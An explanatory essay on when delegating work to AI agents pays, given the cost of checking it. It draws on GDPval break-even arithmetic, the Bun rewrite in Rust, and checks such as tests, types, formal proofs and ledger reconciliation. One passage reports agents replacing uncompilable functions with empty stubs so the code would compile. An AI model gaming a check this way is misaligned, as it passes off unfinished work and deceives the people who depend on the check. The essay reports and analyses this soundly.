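# Verification cost and when it pays to delegate work to AI agents

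## What does it mean to delegate work to an AI agent and to check it?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a multi-step task with little or no human input between steps. A person says what they want, and the agent works for minutes or days and returns a finished piece of work, such as a program, a spreadsheet or a market analysis. Delegation means letting an agent produce work that a person would otherwise produce, while a person or firm stays answerable for it.

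In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat delegation as more than splitting a job into parts, because it also assigns authority and responsibility and so raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. According to Spinellis, in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, a person who delegates work to an agent must still specify the result, grant only the authority needed, monitor progress, verify the output and remain accountable. Verification means finding out whether finished work is correct and fit for its purpose. Its cost is the time, money and expertise needed to check one result to the required standard. Several writers now hold that this cost, rather than the agent's ability, decides whether delegating is worth it.

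*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large example of delegation, in which Sumner used AI agents to move Bun, a widely used toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Over 11 days in May 2026, up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked on it at once, some writing code, some looking for faults and some applying fixes. Sumner watched the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and so has an interest in how the project is seen, but the account is detailed enough to show where the resources went.

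### Three ways of working

A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it and use the result unchecked. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the choice among these three options, which it calls manual work, verified delegation and pure delegation. Pure delegation is often negligent, but it produces fewer failures than manual work if the agent gets that kind of task right more often than the worker does.

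Checking can also mean anything from two minutes of skimming to two days of work. In the model, verification effort starts at zero and has diminishing returns. A quick look catches the glaring errors, but catching the subtle ones requires recomputing the result, comparing it with outside sources or consulting a specialist.

Manual work has also changed. In *Agentics*, Clifford, chief technology officer of Nori, a company that sells agent services, reports rarely typing code by hand any more. Clifford's realistic alternative to delegation is to work alongside the agent and guide every structural decision, which takes as much thought as writing the code but is faster. Production cost, as used here, is what a competent person would spend to do the task without the agent, so it overstates what delegation saves someone in Clifford's position.

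### What delegation costs

The bill for a delegated task has five parts. The Bun rewrite incurred all of them.

| Component | What it covers | In the Bun rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the request | Working out and stating what is wanted, and supplying the background | About three hours of discussion that produced a porting guide, then further guidance and a trial on three files |
| Running the agent | Model use and computers | About $165,000 of model use at list prices |
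| Checking | Tests, review, reading | A test suite that made over a million individual checks on each of three reported platforms; two reviewing agents for each change; Sumner's own reading |
| Repairing | Correcting or redoing faulty work | Some 16,000 compiler errors, then 972 files of failing tests |
| Bearing errors that slip through | Harm from faults found after acceptance | 19 known regressions (things that used to work and broke), all since fixed |

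The rows overlap because the $165,000 paid for everything the agents did before Sumner accepted the new code, including reviewing and repairing it. The rows also omit the large cost of writing the test suite. Bun's developers had already written it to test the old version, in a language that did not depend on Zig, so the rewrite got most of the tools needed to check it for free.

Huang and colleagues divide the cost in nearly the same way, into execution, verification, correction and the loss from failure. Their correction term multiplies the chance that the agent is wrong, the chance that the check catches the error, and the cost of having the worker redo the task. A lax check therefore lowers the correction cost as well as the verification cost, because nobody corrects the errors it misses. Those errors add to the loss from failure instead, so counting only the hours spent understates the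 cost of careless delegation.

Their model leaves out the work of making the request. Mollick includes it in *Management as AI superpower*, where he combines the time a person needs to ask for an output, wait for it and evaluate it. Requesting a long piece of work can take substantial effort, because the person has to tell the agent things a colleague would already know.

The last row of the table is the hardest to price. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) combine the costs of running, reviewing and redoing into a break-even formula in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks. They acknowledge that the formula does not capture catastrophic mistakes. The formula also leaves out the review that a human professional's work would commonly have received anyway, which makes the agent look worse than it should. The size of a loss depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the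 action. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one. Bradshaw (2026), in *AI Agent Delegation Is a Checking Problem, Not a Capability Problem*, makes the same point about payments and deleted records, where the cost of an error is that of the worst thing the agent could have touched, rather than that of the task.

The saving of three engineer-years is partly hypothetical, because Sumner does not believe Bun's team would ever have spent a year on a manual rewrite. The realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time, so it is fairer to compare the cost of the rewrite with the value of having it. Cheap agents make it more common to delegate work that nobody would have done by hand, and Spinellis warns that they can tempt people to delegate tasks that were not worth doing.

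### Checking against the request and against the purpose

A specification states the requirements for a piece of work. It may leave out part of what the person wants, so a result can meet the specification and still disappoint them. Checking a result against the specification tends to be easier than checking whether it is what the person wants, especially when the requirements are concrete, such as that the report has ten pages, the totals add up, or the program runs.

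At one stage of the Bun rewrite, Sumner asked the agents to get all the "crates" (Rust's units of code) to compile, or translate automatically into a form the computer can run. The agents took this as permission to replace functions that would not compile with stubs, which are placeholders that do none of the work. Code with stubs compiles, so it met the literal request but not its purpose. Sumner noticed and told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

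Compiling was a proxy there, an easily measured stand-in for the quality one cares about. A false pass is a result that passes its check but is wrong or unfit for its purpose. The 19 regressions were false passes too, and they got through a far more demanding check. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. This happened in a project whose purpose was unusually easy to state, since the new program was supposed to do what the old one did.

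Most work has no old version to compare with, so the checker has to know what its author or client wanted. Clifford argues that this is the real use of a specification, because nobody can verify an implementation without knowing its intent. Writing down the intent therefore helps the checker as much as the agent. Professions learned this long ago. Mollick points to the film director's shot list, the architect's design intent document and the US Marines' five-paragraph order, all meant to help one person carry out what another has in mind.

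How much this matters depends on how particular the person is. Mollick once asked an agent for an adventure game in the style of the 1980s, specified little else, and was delighted with the result. Almost any playable game would have done, so there was hardly anything to check. A company that wants software for its own payroll has much more to check. Some work can be judged only by how people react to it. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a compelling logo, which needs rounds of human feedback because no list of requirements can settle whether a design succeeds.

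### When checking is easier than doing

Checking work can take less effort than producing it. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, collects examples that have become standard in this discussion. A sudoku takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many candidates against the constraints, but anyone can check a completed grid by looking along its rows, columns and boxes. Wei's larger example is a website like Instagram, which took a team of engineers years to write, though a layperson can quickly see whether it is working. That quick check covers only what a visitor can see, such as whether the pages load and the photographs appear, and not whether the site stores passwords safely.

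Other tasks take about as much work to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. Wei puts writing some data-processing programs in the same group, because understanding another person's code well enough to trust it can take as long as writing one's own.

Sometimes checking work takes longer than doing it. Fact-checking every statement in an essay, for example, may take longer than writing the essay did. Testing a new diet takes years, even though someone can propose it in one sentence.

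Office tasks differ in how much easier they are to check than to do. Bradshaw imagines a weekly job of comparing a supplier's price list with the contract. Finding the changed prices is slow and tedious, but checking the agent's list of them is mechanical. The checker confirms that the number of rows matches, the totals agree with the previous run, and each changed price refers to a clause. Bradshaw's second example is a summary of a quarter's customer feedback. To know whether the summary is faithful, someone has to read the feedback, which is the work they hoped to avoid.

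The price list is easy to check partly because the agent returns evidence along with its answer. An agent that only had to say all the figures were correct could do so just as easily without looking. Preparation also helps. Wei observes that a competition mathematics problem becomes trivial to check once one has the answer key, and that a good set of tests does the same for many programming problems. The effort of verification therefore depends on what somebody has built or written beforehand. The work of preparing it counts too, spread over all the results it will help to check.

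Delegating work can increase the effort needed to check it. Someone who writes an essay carefully looks up the facts along the way and learns which ones are shaky, but someone who receives the same essay from an agent starts without that knowledge. Clifford describes the equivalent in programming, where a developer who never forms a mental picture of the code has skipped the first pass of checking and does not know which parts need a second. Some of the effort that seems to go into producing work by hand is really checking, and this is easy to overlook when an agent does the producing.

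Wei is mainly interested in how the asymmetry affects what AI can learn, and proposes a "verifier's law" that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Whether delegation is worthwhile depends instead on how much time and effort people spend on checking. An expert may need an hour to check a result before it goes to a client, even if an automatic scorer can grade the same task in seconds during training.

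### The strong and weak forms of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that delegating a task to an AI agent is worthwhile only when checking the result takes much less effort than producing it. Easy checking is then necessary but not sufficient, since an agent that nearly always fails wastes time even if its failures are found quickly. The weak form is that easy checking makes delegation worthwhile more often, so of two otherwise similar tasks, the one that is easier to check is the better candidate.

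Bradshaw comes close to the strong form, advising readers to delegate tasks that take far less effort to check than to produce "and keep the rest". In the body of the essay, however, Bradshaw does not rule out delegating tasks that lack an easy check, and accepts a rough first attempt where corrections take a minute.

Clifford compares the effort needed to implement a task with the effort needed to verify the result. If both are easy, the method hardly matters. Clifford recommends delegating freely when the task is hard to implement but easy to verify, and taking part in every step when it is easy to implement but hard to verify. It is easiest to go wrong when both are hard, because an hour of agent time might replace weeks of work, which tempts people to keep rerunning the agent without doing the thinking that a proper check would require. *Agents can't check their own work*, another practitioners'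 essay, makes the general complaint that agents have made work easier to produce without making it any easier to know whether the work does what its owner intended.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue for a related condition, that an agent must produce an output cheaply and a human must be able to verify it affordably. In their model, verification is affordable if it costs no more than the task is worth, so a check as expensive as doing the job by hand could still qualify if the result were valuable enough. They also argue that firms can find it privately profitable to deploy agents whose work nobody has verified, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form if "pays" means "pays the firm that delegates".

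Part of the strong form follows from arithmetic for a person who checks every result in full. If checking takes as much effort as doing the work, that person saves nothing, and the request, the agent and any repairs add to the total. The remaining disagreement is about how much less effort "much less" has to mean and whether full checking is always necessary. Mollick addresses the first question with a task that takes an hour to do and half an hour to check, which is worth delegating only if the agent is very likely to succeed. Huang and colleagues address the second, since in their model a rational worker sometimes does best by not checking at all. One well-documented kind of work that is hard to check and still worth delegating would refute the strong form. It would not refute the weak form, which is false only if delegation is worthwhile no more often when checking is easy.

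## How cheap must checking be for delegation to pay?

We can put a number on "much less effort". In an appendix to *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues give a short formula for the average time a task takes when an agent tries it first and an expert reviews the result. OpenAI measured real working times to use in the formula.

### What OpenAI measured

GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work, and each task comes with a human expert's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

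The time and cost figures come from a published subset of 220 tasks. OpenAI's models attempted them with web search and a tool for running code. Experts from the same occupation then ranked each result against the human version without knowing which was which, although a model's style may sometimes have given it away. Four quantities go into the formula:

- H is the time an expert needs to do the task unaided. It averages 404 minutes, as reported by the experts and checked by others in their occupation.
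- R is the time an expert needs to review the agent's result. It averages 109 minutes, which is how long graders took the first time they assessed a given task.
- M is the time the agent needs. For GPT-5, OpenAI's strongest model in the test, it works out at about 4.5 minutes.
- w is the acceptance rate. Patwardhan and colleagues use the model's win rate against the human expert to stand for it.

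The review time is the least reliable of these. Graders had a human expert's version to compare against, which nobody has when delegating real work. Reading that version took time, but it also showed them what a good answer looked like. They also didn't have to sign the result and send it to a client.

The win rate is a strict measure of acceptance, since a result can be worse than an experienced professional's and still be usable. It is also unclear whether the rate counts ties. The appendix describes GPT-5's 39.0% as the share of its results that graders rated better than the human's. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) lists GPT-5 at 38.8% for wins and ties together and 35.5% for clear wins, so the 39.0% probably includes ties.

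### The break-even point

Suppose an expert lets the agent try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result is not good enough. The run and the review take M + R whatever happens. Redoing the task takes H, and the expert has to do that in a share 1 − w of cases. The average time is therefore

M + R + (1 − w)H

Doing the task by hand takes H. The difference between the two is wH − (M + R), so delegation saves time only if

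wH > M + R

The left side is the average time the agent saves the expert before checking, and the right side is the time needed to find out whether the agent succeeded. Dividing both sides by H shows that the acceptance rate must exceed the ratio of run and review time to production time. Using GDPval's averages and ignoring the agent's few minutes of run time, that ratio is 109/404, or about 27%.

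The published results fall on both sides of this threshold. The table shows speed relative to an unaided expert, so a figure below 1 means using the agent took longer.

| Model | Acceptance rate | Generation alone | One attempt, with review | Repeated attempts, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
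| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that models are roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, but notes that this excludes the human oversight, iteration and integration needed in a real workplace. Once review and rework are counted, a 90-fold advantage shrinks to 12%. GPT-4o was the fastest at producing results but added an hour to its user's work per task, while GPT-5 took over three times as long to produce a result and saved 44 minutes.

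Measured in money, the threshold is slightly lower, at about 24%, because an average task costs $361 to do and $86 to review. Running GPT-5 cost less than a dollar. The 24% threshold applies if the reviewer earns the occupation's median wage, but it rises to 48% if only someone paid twice as much can judge the result.

The 27% figure depends on several choices. A table of task characteristics in the same paper gives a mean of 9.49 hours for the 220 tasks, and using that mean would lower break-even to 19%. The formula also leaves out any review of the expert's own work. Adding the same 109-minute review there would lower GPT-5's threshold from 28% to 22%.

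Using averages has the opposite effect. Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, so agents tended to succeed on the tasks where success saves the least time. The published estimates miss this because they multiply the average acceptance rate by the average task length. If half the tasks take 100 minutes and half take 708, and the agent succeeds on 50% of the short ones and 28% of the long ones, the averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the saving drops from 44 minutes to 11. Someone who can tell beforehand which tasks suit the agent will do better than these averages, and OpenAI expects the savings to come especially from the tasks where models are strongest.

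### The ceiling on savings

If the agent never failed, the expert would have nothing to redo but would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each result. With GPT-5's running time added, each task would take 113.5 minutes, a speedup of about 3.6 times over doing it by hand. As long as someone reviews every result in full, improving the quality of the agent's work can't raise the speedup any further. An agent that finished instantly would raise it only to 3.7, while halving the review time would raise it to almost 7.

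For weak agents, though, the quality of the work matters more than review time. Each percentage point added to the acceptance rate saves about four minutes per task. At GPT-5's acceptance rate, redoing failed work takes an average of 246 minutes per task, more than twice as long as review. Review takes longer than redoing failed work only when the acceptance rate is above 73%.

Several agents have passed that point. GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons in December 2025, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4 the following March. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are the latest figures that fit the formula, because the launch table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, instead gives Elo scores from a variant of the test, which rank models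 against one another but don't provide an acceptance rate.

The next table shows the results of the one-attempt formula for these rates, using the 2025 values of H and R. The running time of the newer models is uncertain. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 works at more than 11 times the speed of an expert, which allows for up to 37 minutes per task, so the table includes results for both 4.5 and 37 minutes.

| Agent | Acceptance rate | Average time redoing failures | Speed if the agent runs 4.5 minutes | Speed if it runs 37 minutes |
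|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 132 min | 1.6x | 1.5x |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 118 min | 1.7x | 1.5x |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 80 min | 2.1x | 1.8x |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 69 min | 2.2x | 1.9x |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 61 min | 2.3x | 2.0x |
| A perfect agent | 100% | 0 min | 3.6x | 2.8x |

These speeds are illustrative, because nobody has published new review times to go with the new acceptance rates. Reviews may have become shorter as professionals got used to the work, or longer if the remaining errors are harder to spot in a polished document. If review still takes 109 minutes, an average task takes about 175 minutes in total with GPT-5.5, down from 360 with GPT-5. Removing every remaining failure would save at most another 61 minutes.

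The ceiling applies only to people who review every result in full. Someone who checks some results lightly, or not at all, can exceed it but will let more errors through.

### Trying again

An expert who rejects a result can ask the agent for another instead of taking over. If each attempt has the same chance of success, and the expert gives up after n attempts and does the task by hand, the average time is

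(M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ)/w + (1 − w)ⁿH

The fraction in the first term is the average number of attempts. The second term is the cost of doing the task by hand, multiplied by the chance that all n attempts fail. Subtracting the whole expression from H and rearranging gives the saving:

(wH − (M + R)) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ)/w

The first bracket is the saving from a single attempt, and the rest is again the average number of attempts. Retrying therefore has the same break-even point as trying once, and only multiplies the gain or loss. An expert who retries until the agent succeeds needs 2.6 attempts on average with GPT-5, which increases the saving from 44 minutes to 113. With GPT-4o, the expert needs eight attempts on average, and the loss grows from one hour to eight. The published figures for repeated attempts match this case of unlimited retries.

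The formula's weak point is its assumption that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If GPT-5's 39% success rate meant that it always succeeded on 39% of tasks and always failed on the rest, every retry would fail, and one retry after each failure would turn the average gain of 44 minutes into a loss of 25 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues think their formula instead understates the gain, because a professional would adjust the request after seeing what went wrong and would review the next version faster.

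Retrying suits routine work, where failures are partly bad luck, better than tasks the agent does not understand. A customer quoted by OpenAI used GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 property tax and homeowners' association websites, and reported success on 95% at the first attempt and 100% within three. This is roughly what we would expect if every attempt had an independent 95% chance of success, since all three attempts would then fail on only about four sites.

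If review took no time, unlimited retries would take M/w. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) had already proposed comparing models by the monetary version of this, the cost of one attempt divided by the probability of a correct answer. They also compared it with the cost of hiring a human expert. On complex quantitative problems, they found that the lowest available cost of a correct answer halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025.

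Their test problems, such as arithmetic and competition mathematics, come with known answers, so checking a result takes no expert time. Most delegated work has no answer key, so a person who retries until the result is right has to review each attempt. Without review, GPT-5's cost-of-pass on GDPval would be about $2 per accepted result, compared with $361 for the human expert. Adding an $86 review to every attempt raises GPT-5's figure to about $222.

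### The request and the repair

GDPval's models received a complete request with all the necessary files, and the formula omits the time a person spends writing that request. If that time is S, the condition becomes wH > S + M + R, and GPT-5's 44-minute gain disappears if the request takes longer than 44 minutes to write.

When OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. On an average GDPval task, each percentage point added to the acceptance rate saves about four minutes, so spending 20 more minutes explaining the task breaks even if it raises the rate by five points.

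The time spent writing the request matters more on short tasks. *Management as AI superpower* describes a one-hour task that takes half an hour to check. If the agent runs for five minutes, the basic formula gives a break-even acceptance rate of just 58%. Adding ten minutes to write the request raises that to 75%, which is closer to Mollick's advice to delegate such a task only when success is very likely. Mollick also points out that the person can do something else while the agent runs, in which case the five minutes hardly count. On a ten-hour task, a person could spend three hours writing the request and checking the result and still break even at an acceptance rate of 30%.

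The other simplification is the assumption that an expert discards every rejected result and starts over. Part of a rejected result is often usable, and even when none of it is, the reviewer has already read the background material. If fixing a rejected result takes a fraction c of the time needed to start over, the rework term falls from (1 − w)H to c(1 − w)H. With GPT-5's figures and c = 0.5, an average task takes 237 minutes, and the speed-up rises from 1.12 to 1.7. Even if experts rejected every result, delegating to GPT-5 would still save time if fixing the results took less than 72% of the time needed to start over.

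Some evidence suggests that many rejected results were worth keeping. OpenAI asked other experts to rate a sample of the GPT-5 results that had lost to the human version. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, 23% as better than the human version, and the rest as acceptable but weaker. If an employer would have used everything not rated bad or catastrophic, GPT-5's true acceptance rate was about 82%, and its speed-up with one attempt was 2.2 rather than 1.12. The standard for acceptance therefore matters as much as the advance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

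The formula ignores errors that reviewers miss, which could undo such gains. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures, or nearly 2% of all its results, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If reviewers missed one in ten of these, a rate chosen purely for illustration, about one delegated task in 550 would end in a catastrophe. GPT-5 saved $54 per task with one attempt, so an average harm of $30,000 per catastrophe would cancel the saving. Human experts make dangerous mistakes too, and only the difference should count against the agent, but the GDPval figures do not include a rate for human experts.

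### How much is "much"?

Setting aside harm from missed errors, the break-even formula puts a limit on the cost of checking that depends on how often the agent succeeds. Checking must cost less than a tenth as much as production if the agent succeeds one time in ten, but can cost almost nine tenths as much if it succeeds nine times in ten. Requiring checking to be much cheaper than production is therefore a good rule for weak agents but too strict for reliable ones.

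The word "much" makes more sense for someone who wants a large saving rather than any saving at all. To save a quarter of the production time with one attempt and no partial repair, the share of production time spent on checking can be at most the acceptance rate minus 25 percentage points. To save half, the limit is the acceptance rate minus 50 points. In the table, checking includes writing the request and running the agent.

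| Acceptance rate | Most that checking can take to break even | To save a quarter | To save half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% of production time | 5% | Impossible |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | Only if checking is free |
| 70% | 70% | 45% | 20% |
| 90% | 90% | 65% | 40% |

The weak form follows from the formula. When two tasks have the same production time, running time and acceptance rate, which real tasks rarely do, delegation saves one more minute on the second task for every minute less it takes to check.

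For work that nobody would do by hand, the value of the work, V, replaces production cost, and delegation pays if wV exceeds the cost of running the agent and reviewing its output. For example, a firm wouldn't pay an expert $361 to produce a market analysis worth only $150 to it. Delegating the analysis with an $86 review would pay if the agent succeeded at least about 58% of the time, which is more than twice the success rate required with the same review for work the firm needed anyway.

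## Why are code with tests and structured data cheap to check?

OpenAI's graders took an average of 109 minutes to review one piece of professional work, while Bun's test suite makes over a million checks on a program without anyone reading the code. Computer scientists have a theory of how the problems themselves account for part of this difference. The rest depends on what people built before the agent started.

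### Problems whose answers are quick to check

Suppose a customer with 40 unpaid invoices sends a payment without saying which ones it covers. An agent has to find a set of invoices that adds up to exactly that amount. Trying every combination would take about 1.1 trillion sums. There are faster methods, but nobody has found one that stays fast as both the number of invoices and the amounts grow. But anyone can check a proposed answer by adding up the invoices in it.

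This problem is in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The checking time then grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the question is whether any set of invoices matches the payment, and the list of those invoices is the certificate. NP contains another class, P, made up of the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

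The definition guarantees a certificate only for "yes" answers. If an agent reports that no combination matches, it has no short list to show, and the person may have to repeat the search to be sure. Similarly, an agent can point to a flaw it finds in a program, but it has nothing comparable to show if it finds none.

A certificate also proves only that the answer meets the stated condition. If no invoice is above $5,000, the 1.1 trillion combinations share at most 20 million possible totals, counted in cents. On average, about 55,000 combinations have the same total, and the customer meant only one of them.

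### When producing is easier than checking

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that the complexity class NP gives people the wrong intuition about whether verification is easier than generation. NP includes only problems whose answers are easy to verify, so it can't show that verification is easier in general. As a counterexample, Wentworth notes that anyone can write a program that eventually stops running, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop.

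One commenter objected that a person who asks an agent for a program that halts can reject one so convoluted that nobody can tell whether it halts. The commenter compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is hard to verify that a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough, but the person can ask for a taller pile.

The agent can also supply evidence that makes its work easier to check. It is very hard to confirm that a large number is the product of exactly two primes from the number alone, but easy if the agent also provides the primes, which the checker can multiply.

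Checking is hard when an adversary may have hidden something, because the adversary needs only one hiding place and so the checker has to examine them all. It is also hard when a claim covers every possible input, such as the claim that a program never leaks a password. Sending the work back is less useful in these cases, since the next version may look just as good and have a different flaw. A person can confirm a flaw once someone points it out, but fixing flaws one by one doesn't establish that none are left.

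According to the same discussion, people tend to outsource problems that are easy to check, so the examples that come to mind make checking look easier than it is. For someone deciding whether to delegate a task, the general difficulty of checking matters less than whether they can insist on work in a form that is easy to check. They often can when the work is code, tables of data or formal proofs.

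### What makes a check cheap

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task suitable for training AI, and four of them also make delegated work easy to check. People agree on what a good result is, the check takes seconds, it can run on many results at once, and its result correlates closely with the quality of the work, which Wei calls low noise. The fifth property is a graded score for ranking solutions, which is more useful for training than for deciding whether to accept the work.

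Tests can fail even when the code is correct. Several of Bun's tests, for example, timed out on the debug build, a slower version of the program that developers use to find faults. Someone has to investigate each false alarm or learn to ignore it.

Delegated work is also easier to repair when a failed check shows where the error is, a property Wei doesn't list. In the Bun port, Sumner's workflow grouped the compiler errors by file and divided them among the agents. For each failing test, it saved a record of what the program was doing when it failed. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. A reviewer's opinion that the new code seemed unreliable would not have given the workflow specific errors to assign.

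### Tests, types and comparisons

A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an answer the test's author wrote down. Bun's suite has 60,624 tests in 4,174 files on Debian, a version of Linux. A computer runs the tests after each change and lists the failures.

One of Bun's tests gives its reader for TOML, a format for settings files, 25,000 nested tables. The test passes only if the reader returns an error message, because the old version ran out of memory on that input. The Rust version needed less memory, so it read the whole input and failed the test. A failure shows only that the program didn't do what the test requires, and somebody still has to decide whether the program or the test is wrong.

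Tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. Fuzzing covers more by generating inputs automatically and watching for crashes, which are errors no matter what the correct output is. Since the port, a fuzzer has run Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, 100 billion times. This led to about 15 proposed fixes, and a person reviews each one.

A type checker examines code without running it. Each variable and function has a type, such as text or a whole number, and the checker confirms that every use matches. If the code passes text to a function that needs a number, the checker reports the line. Because it checks types rather than particular values, its guarantee covers every input. But it only catches type errors, so a function that adds a discount instead of subtracting it still passes.

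Rust's compiler applies the same approach to memory. It tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use a piece after releasing it. As the commenter advised for halting programs, it rejects whatever it can't confirm, including some code that would have run safely. Programmers can mark code as "unsafe" to do things the compiler can't verify. About 27,000 of the port's 780,000 lines were in unsafe blocks when Sumner wrote about it, and those lines need other checks.

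Bun was rewritten in Rust because of memory errors. Its developers had been preventing them through close attention and review, and Sumner had considered enforcing a strict style guide. Rust's compiler catches many of these errors before the program runs. Much of the benefit of the $165,000 rewrite is therefore that all of Bun's future code will take less work to check.

Differential testing runs an old program and a new one on the same inputs and compares the outputs. The old program's outputs serve as the right answers, so nobody has to write them down. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Anthropic's programming agent that works this way. The agent first extracts rules from the old code, with references to the lines they came from, and a person approves a plan. After writing the new version, the agent runs both programs and checks that the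 results match within a stated tolerance for rounding differences. It then tries unusual inputs.

In the last step, the agent plants defects in the code to see whether the tests catch them. If the tests miss most of these defects, passing the tests provides little reassurance about the real program.

Comparing two programs can't reveal errors that they share. Bun's port copied an off-by-one counting error from the Zig code for storing long file names. The Zig version had room for 8.4 million names, but another porting mistake cut that to 270,272. The inherited error started causing crashes only when real projects exceeded the lower limit.

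### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. The software follows a proof down to the axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*).

In the proof assistant Lean, a person or an agent states a theorem and writes a proof. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proof, however long it is, once they confirm that it adds no assumptions of its own. They still need to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, because the kernel also accepts a valid proof of a wrongly stated theorem.

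Formal proofs let us check claims about every input. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Testing cannot establish this because there are infinitely many cases, but a finite proof can. Similarly, in Wentworth's example, an agent can return a program along with a proof that it halts, and checking that proof is routine. The agent then has the harder job of finding the proof and writing out every step.

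### Checks on structured data

In structured data, each fact has a fixed place, so a program can compare it with a rule or with another record. A schema specifies which fields a record must have and what each may contain. A control total is a count or sum taken from the source documents to compare with the same figure in the finished records. Reconciliation compares each record with a separate source.

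Suppose an agent reads four invoices from a supplier and enters them in a firm's ledger. The supplier also sends a monthly statement.

| Invoice | Supplier's statement | Agent's entry | Agent's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | $1,250 | $1,250 | Supplies |
| 1042 | $480 | $840 | Supplies |
| 1043 | $2,000 | $2,000 | Equipment |
| 1044 | $430 | $430 | Repairs |
| Total | $4,160 | $4,520 | |

The schema check passes all four entries, because each has a new invoice number, a positive amount and a category from the firm's list. It would have stopped an invoice dated 31 June. The control total shows that the ledger is $360 too high. That difference is divisible by nine, a traditional clue that someone has swapped two neighbouring digits, since this always changes a number by a multiple of nine. Reconciliation then finds the mistake in invoice 1042. It would also catch two errors that cancelled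 out, which the control total would miss. A computer can run all three checks in well under a second.

Once someone corrects invoice 1042, every check passes, but the ledger is still wrong. Invoice 1043 was for repairing a machine, and the agent recorded it as new equipment. The statement lists amounts but not purposes, so the checks can't use it to test the category. The firm should count the whole $2,000 as a cost this year. If it spreads equipment costs evenly over five years, it will count only $400 this year and overstate its profit by $1,600. Somebody who knows the accounting rule has to read the invoice to catch the error.

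The checks would also miss a charge for a repair that never happened, because the invoice and the statement both come from the supplier and would agree. Reconciliation needs a source that doesn't share the error, such as a job sheet signed by the firm's own staff.

### Paying for the check in advance

Somebody has to write the tests or build the reconciliation program. If that costs F, each use costs a further v, and n tasks share the same check, then checking costs this much per task:

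F/n + v

Suppose it takes 30 minutes to check a batch of invoices by hand. Writing a program to run the three checks takes 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes, and someone then spends three minutes per batch reviewing whatever it flags.

| Batches checked | Share of building cost | Cost of each use | Total per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 min | 3 min | 123 min |
| 45 | 26.7 min | 3 min | 29.7 min |
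| 100 | 12 min | 3 min | 15 min |
| 1,000 | 1.2 min | 3 min | 4.2 min |

The program takes less total time than checking by hand once n exceeds F/(R − v), where R is the time a check by hand takes. Here that is 1,200/27, so the program starts to save time overall with the 45th batch. A firm with one batch a week would take most of a year to reach that point, while a firm with 20 a day would take less than three days. The same task can therefore take less time per batch to check in a large firm than in a small one.

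If suppliers change their invoice layouts often enough to require five hours of reprogramming every 100 batches, upkeep adds three minutes to each batch and moves break-even to the 50th. The comparison also assumes that both methods catch the same errors. Someone reading every invoice might have noticed that number 1043 was for a repair, which the program would miss.

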